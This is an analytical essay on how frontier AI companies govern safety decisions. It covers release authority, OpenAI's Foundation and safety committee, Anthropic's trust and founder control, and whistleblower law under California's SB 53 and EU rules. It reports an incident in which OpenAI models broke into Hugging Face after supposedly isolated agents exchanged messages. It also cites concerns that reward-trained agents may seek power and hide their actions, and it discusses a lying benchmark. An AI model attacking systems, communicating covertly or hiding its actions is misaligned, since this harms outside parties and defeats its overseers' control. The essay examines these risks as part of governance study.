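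Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic planned a route to the board for complaints about the officer. This helps a researcher who believes colleagues skipped a required test, but it helps less if they ran every test and she still thinks the model is dangerous, because nobody has broken a rule. She could comment on the report, but no rule required Anthropic to publish her comment. Anthropic has sometimes published such disagreement anyway. In 2025 it released a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, together with a separate review by an internal team whose job was to challenge the report's conclusions.

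Version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept the officer but changed what happens after a bad finding. Under the "if-then" commitments in earlier versions, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3 instead relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers its models pose and how well it protects against them, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements. It also calls for outside experts to review some Risk Reports, with access to passages withheld from the public. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

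Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the reasons two people at Anthropic gave for this. Kaplan argued that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If one finding by the evaluators can stop the company's main project, everyone with a stake in that project has a reason to dispute it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

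If Karnofsky is right, a strong rule can damage the evidence it depends on, and researchers may speak more freely when their findings have no automatic consequences. The same pressure on researchers could equally justify letting people whose pay and careers don't depend on the project make the findings. Gallagher, writing from the perspective of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, reaches roughly that conclusion. She wants an independent body to write the standards and someone outside the company to verify that it meets them. She also concedes much of Kaplan's case, since she thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

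Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, argued in July 2024 that competition wears down internal safeguards, and predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The rewrite fits their prediction, though it is a single case. The old pledge was never absolute, since Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

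Anthropic's safety researchers lost something close to a veto in February 2026. Before then, if a researcher could show that a model had crossed a threshold and that the safeguards were not ready, the written policy supported her position, and management had to reinterpret it or ask the board to change it. Now her finding goes into an assessment that management weighs against the behaviour of rivals, though the public and some outside experts can read more of the reasoning. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November 2026, but that decision belonged to its chief executive.

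Both companies keep a second document for legal purposes. Gallagher considers Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework much thinner than its voluntary policy, because it defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) addresses Californian and European rules. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

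### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

At Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, one or more internal councils must review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the passage listing the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Approval is a stronger power than recommendation, but the wording lets the company choose which council exercises it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews of safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

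In a passage quoted by METR, the company Meta commits to "stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the risk cannot be reduced. Senior managers decide whether the risk can be reduced, after hearing from internal and outside experts. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision, and the company undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

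xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prefers numbers. It set a limit of 50% on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK, and a model above the limit is not supposed to ship. A numerical rule ought to strengthen the staff who run the test, since a manager cannot argue that 60 is less than 50. But xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", and METR lists it among the companies with conditions for stopping deployment, not among those with conditions for stopping development.

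The table compares the arrangements. The rows for the last four companies reflect their 2025 frameworks, and "not set out" means that the framework does not assign the role to anyone in particular.

| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | To whom safety staff report | Training and internal use | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Technical staff assess; Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designate | Board | Head of safety | Partly in version 2; reviews at each stage since 2026 | Group's reasoning kept on file; staff may request a summary |
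| Anthropic | Testing staff report; other staff comment | Chief executive with responsible scaling officer (version 2.2) | Board | Not set out | Both, but no firm pledge to pause since February 2026 | Anonymous reports of breaches; some internal reviews published |
| Google DeepMind | Testing staff prepare a response plan | Internal councils | Not set out | Not set out | Training, and some large-scale internal use | Not set out |
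| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Not set out | Not set out | Development stops at the critical threshold if the risk cannot be reduced | Not set out |
| Microsoft | Testing staff | Executive officers or delegates | Board oversight | Not set out | Development pauses if the risk cannot be reduced | Staff may raise concerns anonymously |
| xAI | Staff assigned to particular risks | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out | Conditions for deployment only | Not set out |

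The column on reporting lines has the fewest entries. A framework can give an evaluator the right to send her report upwards, but the manager who sets her pay and assigns her next project may have more influence on what she writes in it.

### Whether the companies follow their rules

A written procedure is evidence only of formal authority. Gallagher describes several releases that she thinks broke the developer's own framework. Readers can check the framework's wording in one of these cases.

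In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for protection against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself and not by a user. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the standard applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear.

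Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. The requirement itself does not make long-range autonomy a condition, but the description of the risk beside it does mention it, so OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The critics' reading is stronger, because a condition that appears only in an explanation does not usually limit the rule. OpenAI settled the dispute in its own favour, and no outside body could have overruled it before release.

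xAI's case turned on scope. A week after publishing its limit of 50%, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK, and explained that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. Even a clear number leaves somebody to decide which models it applies to.

Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated a mode of its Gemini model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier model. Google has promised new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first told the Midas Project that the old evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch. Google may have done everything it promised, but outsiders had only its own statements as evidence. Gallagher works for a campaigning group that looks for violations, so her examples cannot show how often companies comply.

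Sometimes a company's rules fail because nobody there realises that they should apply. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Version 2 has a similar weakness because it covers an unreleased model during development only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest a severe risk. Models that turn out to be more capable than OpenAI expected are therefore the most likely to escape review.

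California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is untested. If the suit goes ahead, the court may see what happened to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which no framework can show.

### Three lines of defence

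Banks and other large companies have long used a standard model for checking that managers follow the rules. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks day to day. The second is specialists who advise them, set policies and challenge their judgements, often under a chief risk officer. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. Auditors are employees, but they report to the board, so the managers they examine do not control what the directors hear.

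If a product team shortens a safety test to meet a launch date, the risk specialists should notice and object. If they don't, or if the head of product talks them out of it, an auditor comparing the test logs with the framework should find the gap and tell the board. The auditor can do this without judging whether the model is dangerous, so audits are well suited to catching the gradual drift that Rasmussen described, in which each shortcut looks harmless to the person taking it.

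In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. He named three drawbacks: audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it achieves little if the auditors cannot recognise bad practices. The last is a particular problem in AI, where few people can judge a test of dangerous capabilities and most of them already work for the developers.

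The companies have adopted parts of the three lines of defense model. Microsoft places its framework under independent internal audit and board oversight, which is the closest match to the third line. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework provided for a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for regular independent audits of security controls, but not of how the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive reach their decisions.

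None of these frameworks creates a chief risk officer in Schuett's sense. Anthropic's officer comes closest, but under version 2.2 he both oversaw the policy and helped decide on releases, so he would have been checking some of his own decisions. OpenAI's advisory group belongs in the second line, although its members depend on the chief executive for their seats. A chief risk officer who reported to the chief executive would be similarly dependent, unless only the board could dismiss her. Internal auditors can report a broken rule but cannot stop a release, so their findings matter only if the directors read them and are able to act.

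## What boards, trusts and safety committees can do on paper

A company's directors can act on an auditor's warning because they can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders choose the directors, and most shareholders want the business to grow. At OpenAI, a charity appoints all the directors instead, and at Anthropic, a trust appoints most of them.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it.

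### The charity that controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, according to Stokel-Walker, which would not normally be enough to control it, but it also holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors.

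OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, reviewed the plan and set conditions for not objecting to a revised one. The two states' conditions match on nearly everything that matters for safety. Delaware's are listed in its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

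The most demanding condition is that directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. In the hypothetical release discussed earlier, a director who followed this rule would ignore the company's lost profit and delay the release.

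She could also reply that a delay would hand the lead to less careful companies. The rule doesn't clearly forbid that argument. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI hasn't published what it counts as a safety and security issue. The campaign values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also leaves the Foundation with less to give away.

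California's memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. Its terms apply only to the state and OpenAI, so an employee who believed the company had bypassed its safety committee could probably do no more under the memorandum than inform the attorney general. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for its Class N shares. The notice clause does not let the state refuse the change, but it gives the state time to go to court. The state has since shown it is willing to do that by suing OpenAI over other matters.

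### Who has the last word on a release

The memorandum requires the Safety and Security Committee to remain a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. It can require "mitigation measures" up to and including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is wider than a veto because the committee can also require particular safeguards.

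Once Altman has decided that a model is ready, OpenAI's safety committee can stop the release or set conditions, and he cannot overrule it. But nothing in the memorandum lets the committee release a model that he wants to hold back. Press reports sometimes overstate the committee's power. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), for example, gave it "final authority" over releases. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework understates that power by leaving the decision to the chief executive. It doesn't mention the power to halt a release partly because OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, six months before the memorandum.

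It is harder to tell whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right", in line with earlier practice, but OpenAI has not published the contract. The difference matters most when the committee is overworked, because a launch it had not responded to would be held up only if approval were required.

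The best evidence comes from the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data before its "final review" had caused other delays. This suggests that models do go to the committee before release. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. Perhaps executives accept the committee's authority, or the delays were too short to be worth contesting. The models, dates and lengths of the delays are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever stopped something that management badly wanted.

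The committee's say over training and internal use is less certain. It oversees "model development", and its approval right extends to the company's actions on safety and security, which could include a dangerous training run. But the only stop named in the memorandum is halting a release. On a narrow reading, the committee would have no clear right to stop work on an unreleased model, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

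The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a September 2024 resolution, which it could presumably change. The board would have to warn the attorney general of any material change, but the memorandum does not require his consent. Whether the committee keeps its authority therefore depends on who sits on that board.

### The same directors on both boards

When the memorandum took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. The Foundation had the power to remove the company's directors, which in practice meant that its directors could remove themselves from the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

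The memorandum deals with divided loyalty partly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must attend a yearly course on their separate duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course seems unlikely to help much when one of the teachers works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

A firmer condition required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not also on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which may create conflicts of interest, according to Not For Private Gain. By early September, less than two months before the deadline, the Foundation still did not have a second director who served only on its own board.

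The two states' wording differs slightly here. Delaware asked for two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board. California asked that "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides Kolter serve only on the non-profit's board. A strict reading of California's wording might require someone who was already a director in 2025 to leave the company's board. A new director clearly satisfies Delaware's version, and even the campaign's lawyers did not press the strict reading of California's.

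### What the committee can find out

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These are generous rights for someone outside the board, but they give him access only to what management tells the directors.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much a safety committee can miss when it relies on managers for information. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. After the attack in July, the company took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Even if managers had passed on everything they understood, the committee would have learned of the attack late. It is not publicly known whether anyone told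 the committee about the earlier signs.

The committee could look for such signs itself if it had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any oversight staff by September 2026, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the Foundation has an oversight role. But if he thinks of the Foundation mainly as a donor, he has little reason to hire investigators for it.

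The Foundation could change this fairly easily. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation the employees, models and research it reasonably needs, for free. If the two disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement implementing this is not public either. Employees on loan would presumably return to managers whose work they had just criticised. The committee could avoid that problem by hiring some evaluators of its own, paid by the Foundation, to run the tests with the company's models and data.

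### A safety researcher joins the board

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government. According to the Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear directors discuss a launch but has no vote on dismissing the chief executive. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) had reported that he was joining that board as well.

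Christiano did not join OpenAI's board out of satisfaction with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. His main worry is that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, and a few months might bring more progress than the past nine years. Companies also train their AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

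Christiano thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the danger. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

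This is about as favourable a test of putting a safety researcher on a board as anyone could design. Christiano knows the subject and the company, and his committee can stop a release. He can understand a safety report without an executive's help, and ask why a test didn't cover some way an agent might escape.

But he is one member of a committee whose voting rules are not public. If the others disagree with him, he can argue or resign. His resignation would attract far more attention than an ordinary employee's, so threatening to resign gives him some leverage, but if he left, OpenAI would lose the person best placed to object from inside. His estimates also raise a question of legitimacy, because someone who believes in a 15% chance of catastrophe may want delays that most users would reject, and no voter chose him. The committee's other members reduce that danger by limiting his influence.

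According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. He holds that title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models, so the recusal appears to limit his government work and not his work for the committee. The rule is sensible, but few people can evaluate these models well, and the government lost his help with evaluations when he joined OpenAI's committee.

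### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's board through a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly. To stop a release against his wishes, the trustees would have to learn of the plan and persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a release stopped without going through the board.

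The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in 2026. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Because a trustee can win another term without the chief executive's support, trustees are safer in this respect than the members of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, whom the chief executive appoints.

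In practice, the trust has not always had a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The trust's three directors were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. loops, who writes under a pseudonym, expected Anthropic to amend its certificate of incorporation again before going public, so the tie rule may have changed.

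Because the trust alone elects most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is exempt from some of the usual independence rules, including the need for an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust still elects its own directors, but an executive now helps oversee nominations and corporate governance.

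A supermajority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the lawyers who helped design it. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they called this "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders and wrote that the required majority would grow over time. A critic responded in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the trust's protection from shareholders depended on details Anthropic had not disclosed. For example, if Amazon and Google alone could reach the threshold, the trust would control the board only as long as they allowed it to.

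By October 2026 the company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust. loops found that converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any remaining override would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The flotation may have made an override harder for outside investors. If the founders' majority of the general votes counts towards the supermajority needed for an override, no group of investors can reach it without the founders, and the founders, with enough allies, could remove the trust that is meant to supervise them.

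No known document requires Anthropic to send release decisions to its board or the trust. Frazier had seen none, and the company's old safety policy required only that management inform them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the October prospectus lists Narasimhan and Liddell as its members. Under Delaware law a board can take charge of any important decision, so the directors could insist on approving each new model, but unless they do, the chief executive decides.

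Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose, and no published exception requires them to ignore money when safety is at stake. On paper, OpenAI has the stricter duty and more direct power to stop a release, while the people who choose Anthropic's directors are more independent.

### Founders with the votes

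The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus contained no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added one, which a company owned by seven co-founders now holds. The share gives them 50.1% of the general votes, and they can use those votes to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide. The arrangement has no expiry date.

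This gives considerable power to people with technical knowledge. The seven include Kaplan, the chief science officer, and Chris Olah, who leads research into how models work internally. But giving scientists authority does not by itself protect safety decisions from commercial pressure, because the founders are also owners. Each has roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. This reduces what they personally gain from a launch, but they still have other reasons to want the company to succeed, such as pride in it, loyalty to colleagues and the good that the donations could do.

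At Google, Meta and xAI, founders have similar or greater control, with no trust or charity above them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting rights at Meta, and in autumn 2026 opponents challenged in a Delaware court a plan to preserve his control. xAI is part of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it went public. None of the three companies' safety frameworks names anyone outside management who can halt a release.

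Founder control can help safety if the founder cares about it. Shareholders who want faster growth cannot vote out a founder who delays a model, and he can accept a loss that might get a hired executive fired. But the same voting power protects a founder who ignores a danger. Activist outside investors raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings and asked for more caution. Meta resisted for years, and Zuckerberg's votes made it very hard for the investors to win. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Whether founder control helps depends on the founder's judgement, and safety staff who disagree with him have nobody higher to appeal to.

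### The case for directors from business

Despite these conflicts of interest, executives and investors on a board can use their commercial experience to improve safety. A board made up only of safety researchers might lack that experience. Suppose Altman tells the committee that a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion and drive away several major customers. A researcher may have to take his word for it. A director who has run a large company can ask which contracts contain delivery dates, how many customers have threatened to leave and whether an older model would satisfy them. If her questions reveal that the true cost is a tenth of the estimate, they may help win the delay more than another safety test would.

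Business experience can also include working under safety rules. Novartis cannot sell a drug until regulators have seen trial results, so Narasimhan has experience of holding back a valuable product until the evidence is ready. Directors whom investors and staff already trust would also find it easier to uphold an unpopular decision, such as stopping a launch. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. Investors and customers later asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said no, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

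This argument supports choosing directors who understand business, but not directors who do business with the company or gain when its shares rise. Vélez and Vince might be just as useful to OpenAI's board if their companies were not OpenAI customers. As customers, they have some reason to want a safe product, since a model that leaks a client's data would hurt them, but much less commercial reason to worry about a model that harms strangers.

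Anthropic's rule on financial independence covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Hastings had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express. His own stake is small for a billionaire, and he could not keep the fund's profits. Still, the trustees could avoid the question of financial independence by asking their directors to accept a fixed fee instead of shares.

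Even directors with no conflict of interest would struggle to judge a frontier model on their own. Someone from business can challenge the estimated cost of waiting, and someone like Christiano can challenge the estimated danger, but both need facts that management did not select. The simplest remedy would be for the directors to hire a small technical staff whom only they can dismiss and who have the right to speak to any evaluator without a manager present.

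## What laws and public commitments give safety staff and independent scientists

Company directors learn about a dangerous model mainly from managers, who choose what to pass on. Some laws now help safety staff bypass those managers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, protects certain employees who report dangers to the state, federal authorities or their superiors. Other rules require companies to fund safety work properly or let outsiders check it, but very few let a scientist block a company's actions.

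### Whom California protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower section protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An evaluator who tests models for hacking ability clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who sees her results probably doesn't. The section does not mention contractors.

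The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

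The law also protects her if she reasonably believes that the company has broken SB 53's own rules, and this may help her more often. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reports that her company skipped a test required by its framework is reporting a breach of the law. She doesn't have to show that anyone might die, and she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. For example, critics said that OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disagreed. An OpenAI safety researcher who shared the critics' reading would have had a good claim to protection.

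It matters which document counts as the framework, because Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate one for legal purposes. A researcher who reports a breach of Anthropic's voluntary policy may find that the promise was never in the legal document, which Gallagher considers much thinner. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

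The table shows how SB 53's whistleblower section would apply to several disclosures by a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities at a large developer.

| Disclosure | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She tells her manager that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands | Yes | Catastrophic risk, reported to someone with authority over her |
| She tells California's attorney general the same thing | Yes | The attorney general is a listed recipient |
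| She tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its legal framework requires | Yes | Breach of SB 53, whatever the size of the danger |
| She tells a journalist about the biological weapon | No | The press is not a listed recipient |
| She tells the attorney general that a model could carry out a cyberattack costing $200 million | No, unless the company also broke a rule | Damage below $1 billion |
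| She warns that a chatbot is worsening many users' mental illness | No, unless the company also broke a rule | Not a single incident of a listed kind |
| She tells her manager that three more months of testing would be wise | No | Neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach |

Most disagreements between safety researchers and managers fall under the last row. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects other employees who report breaches of SB 53. This gives the engineer on the product team some protection, but it does not help anyone who thinks a lawful release is unwise.

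The list of recipients also fits the companies' unusual structures badly. "A person with authority over the covered employee" includes the employee's manager, the chief executive and, presumably, the company's directors. It may not include Anthropic's trustees, or a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee who sits only on the Foundation's board.

California's AI law requires every large developer to provide an internal channel that employees can use to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights among the law's merits. The channel gives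 directors some information that managers did not select. But a company can finish testing a model and release it within a quarter, so directors may see a report only after the release. An anonymous employee is also easy to identify when only three people have seen the test result.

If the company dismisses an employee who made a report, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding this it must consider whether the dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

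These protections for her job are strong, but her report does not delay the release. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The attorney general can pass her report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

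### European protection and the pending federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects people in any role, including former employees, contractors and job applicants, a much wider group than SB 53 covers. They may report internally or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an anonymous reporting tool. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had other grounds.

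The directive also protects a researcher who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But she must be reporting a breach of EU law, so a warning about a danger that no rule covers is not protected. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European employment law will probably not protect her from being fired.

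American federal law has no equivalent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protections for private-sector staff generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and usually don't cover warnings about AI. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or reach California's threshold of 50 casualties, so the researcher in the example could safely report the $200 million cyberattack to the government. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades without requiring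 a catastrophe first. But they compare the bill only with SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause and leave out that law's protection for reporting broken rules, which makes California's law look somewhat narrower than it is.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and gives them six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It offers no reward, whereas the American programme for reporting securities fraud can pay informants. That may matter to a researcher with millions of dollars in company shares, who could keep her job after speaking up but lose a lot of money if her report lowered the share price.

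Congress has not passed Senator Grassley's bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

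### Duties that reach inside the company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to shape the relationship between researchers and their managers before something goes wrong, while whistleblower laws help afterward. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

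The safety chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring how well others manage them, and checking the whole system independently. This closely resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. In 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer the responsible scaling officer, which would probably conflict with that rule unless somebody else does the monitoring.

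The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. In principle, this covers the budgets that determine how many tests an evaluator can run, but the company is the first to judge what counts as enough. The code also lists signs of a good risk culture: staff can challenge decisions about risk, those who assess risk have some independence and suitable incentives, and anonymous surveys find that people feel able to raise concerns. The company should also tell its staff about its whistleblower policy every year.

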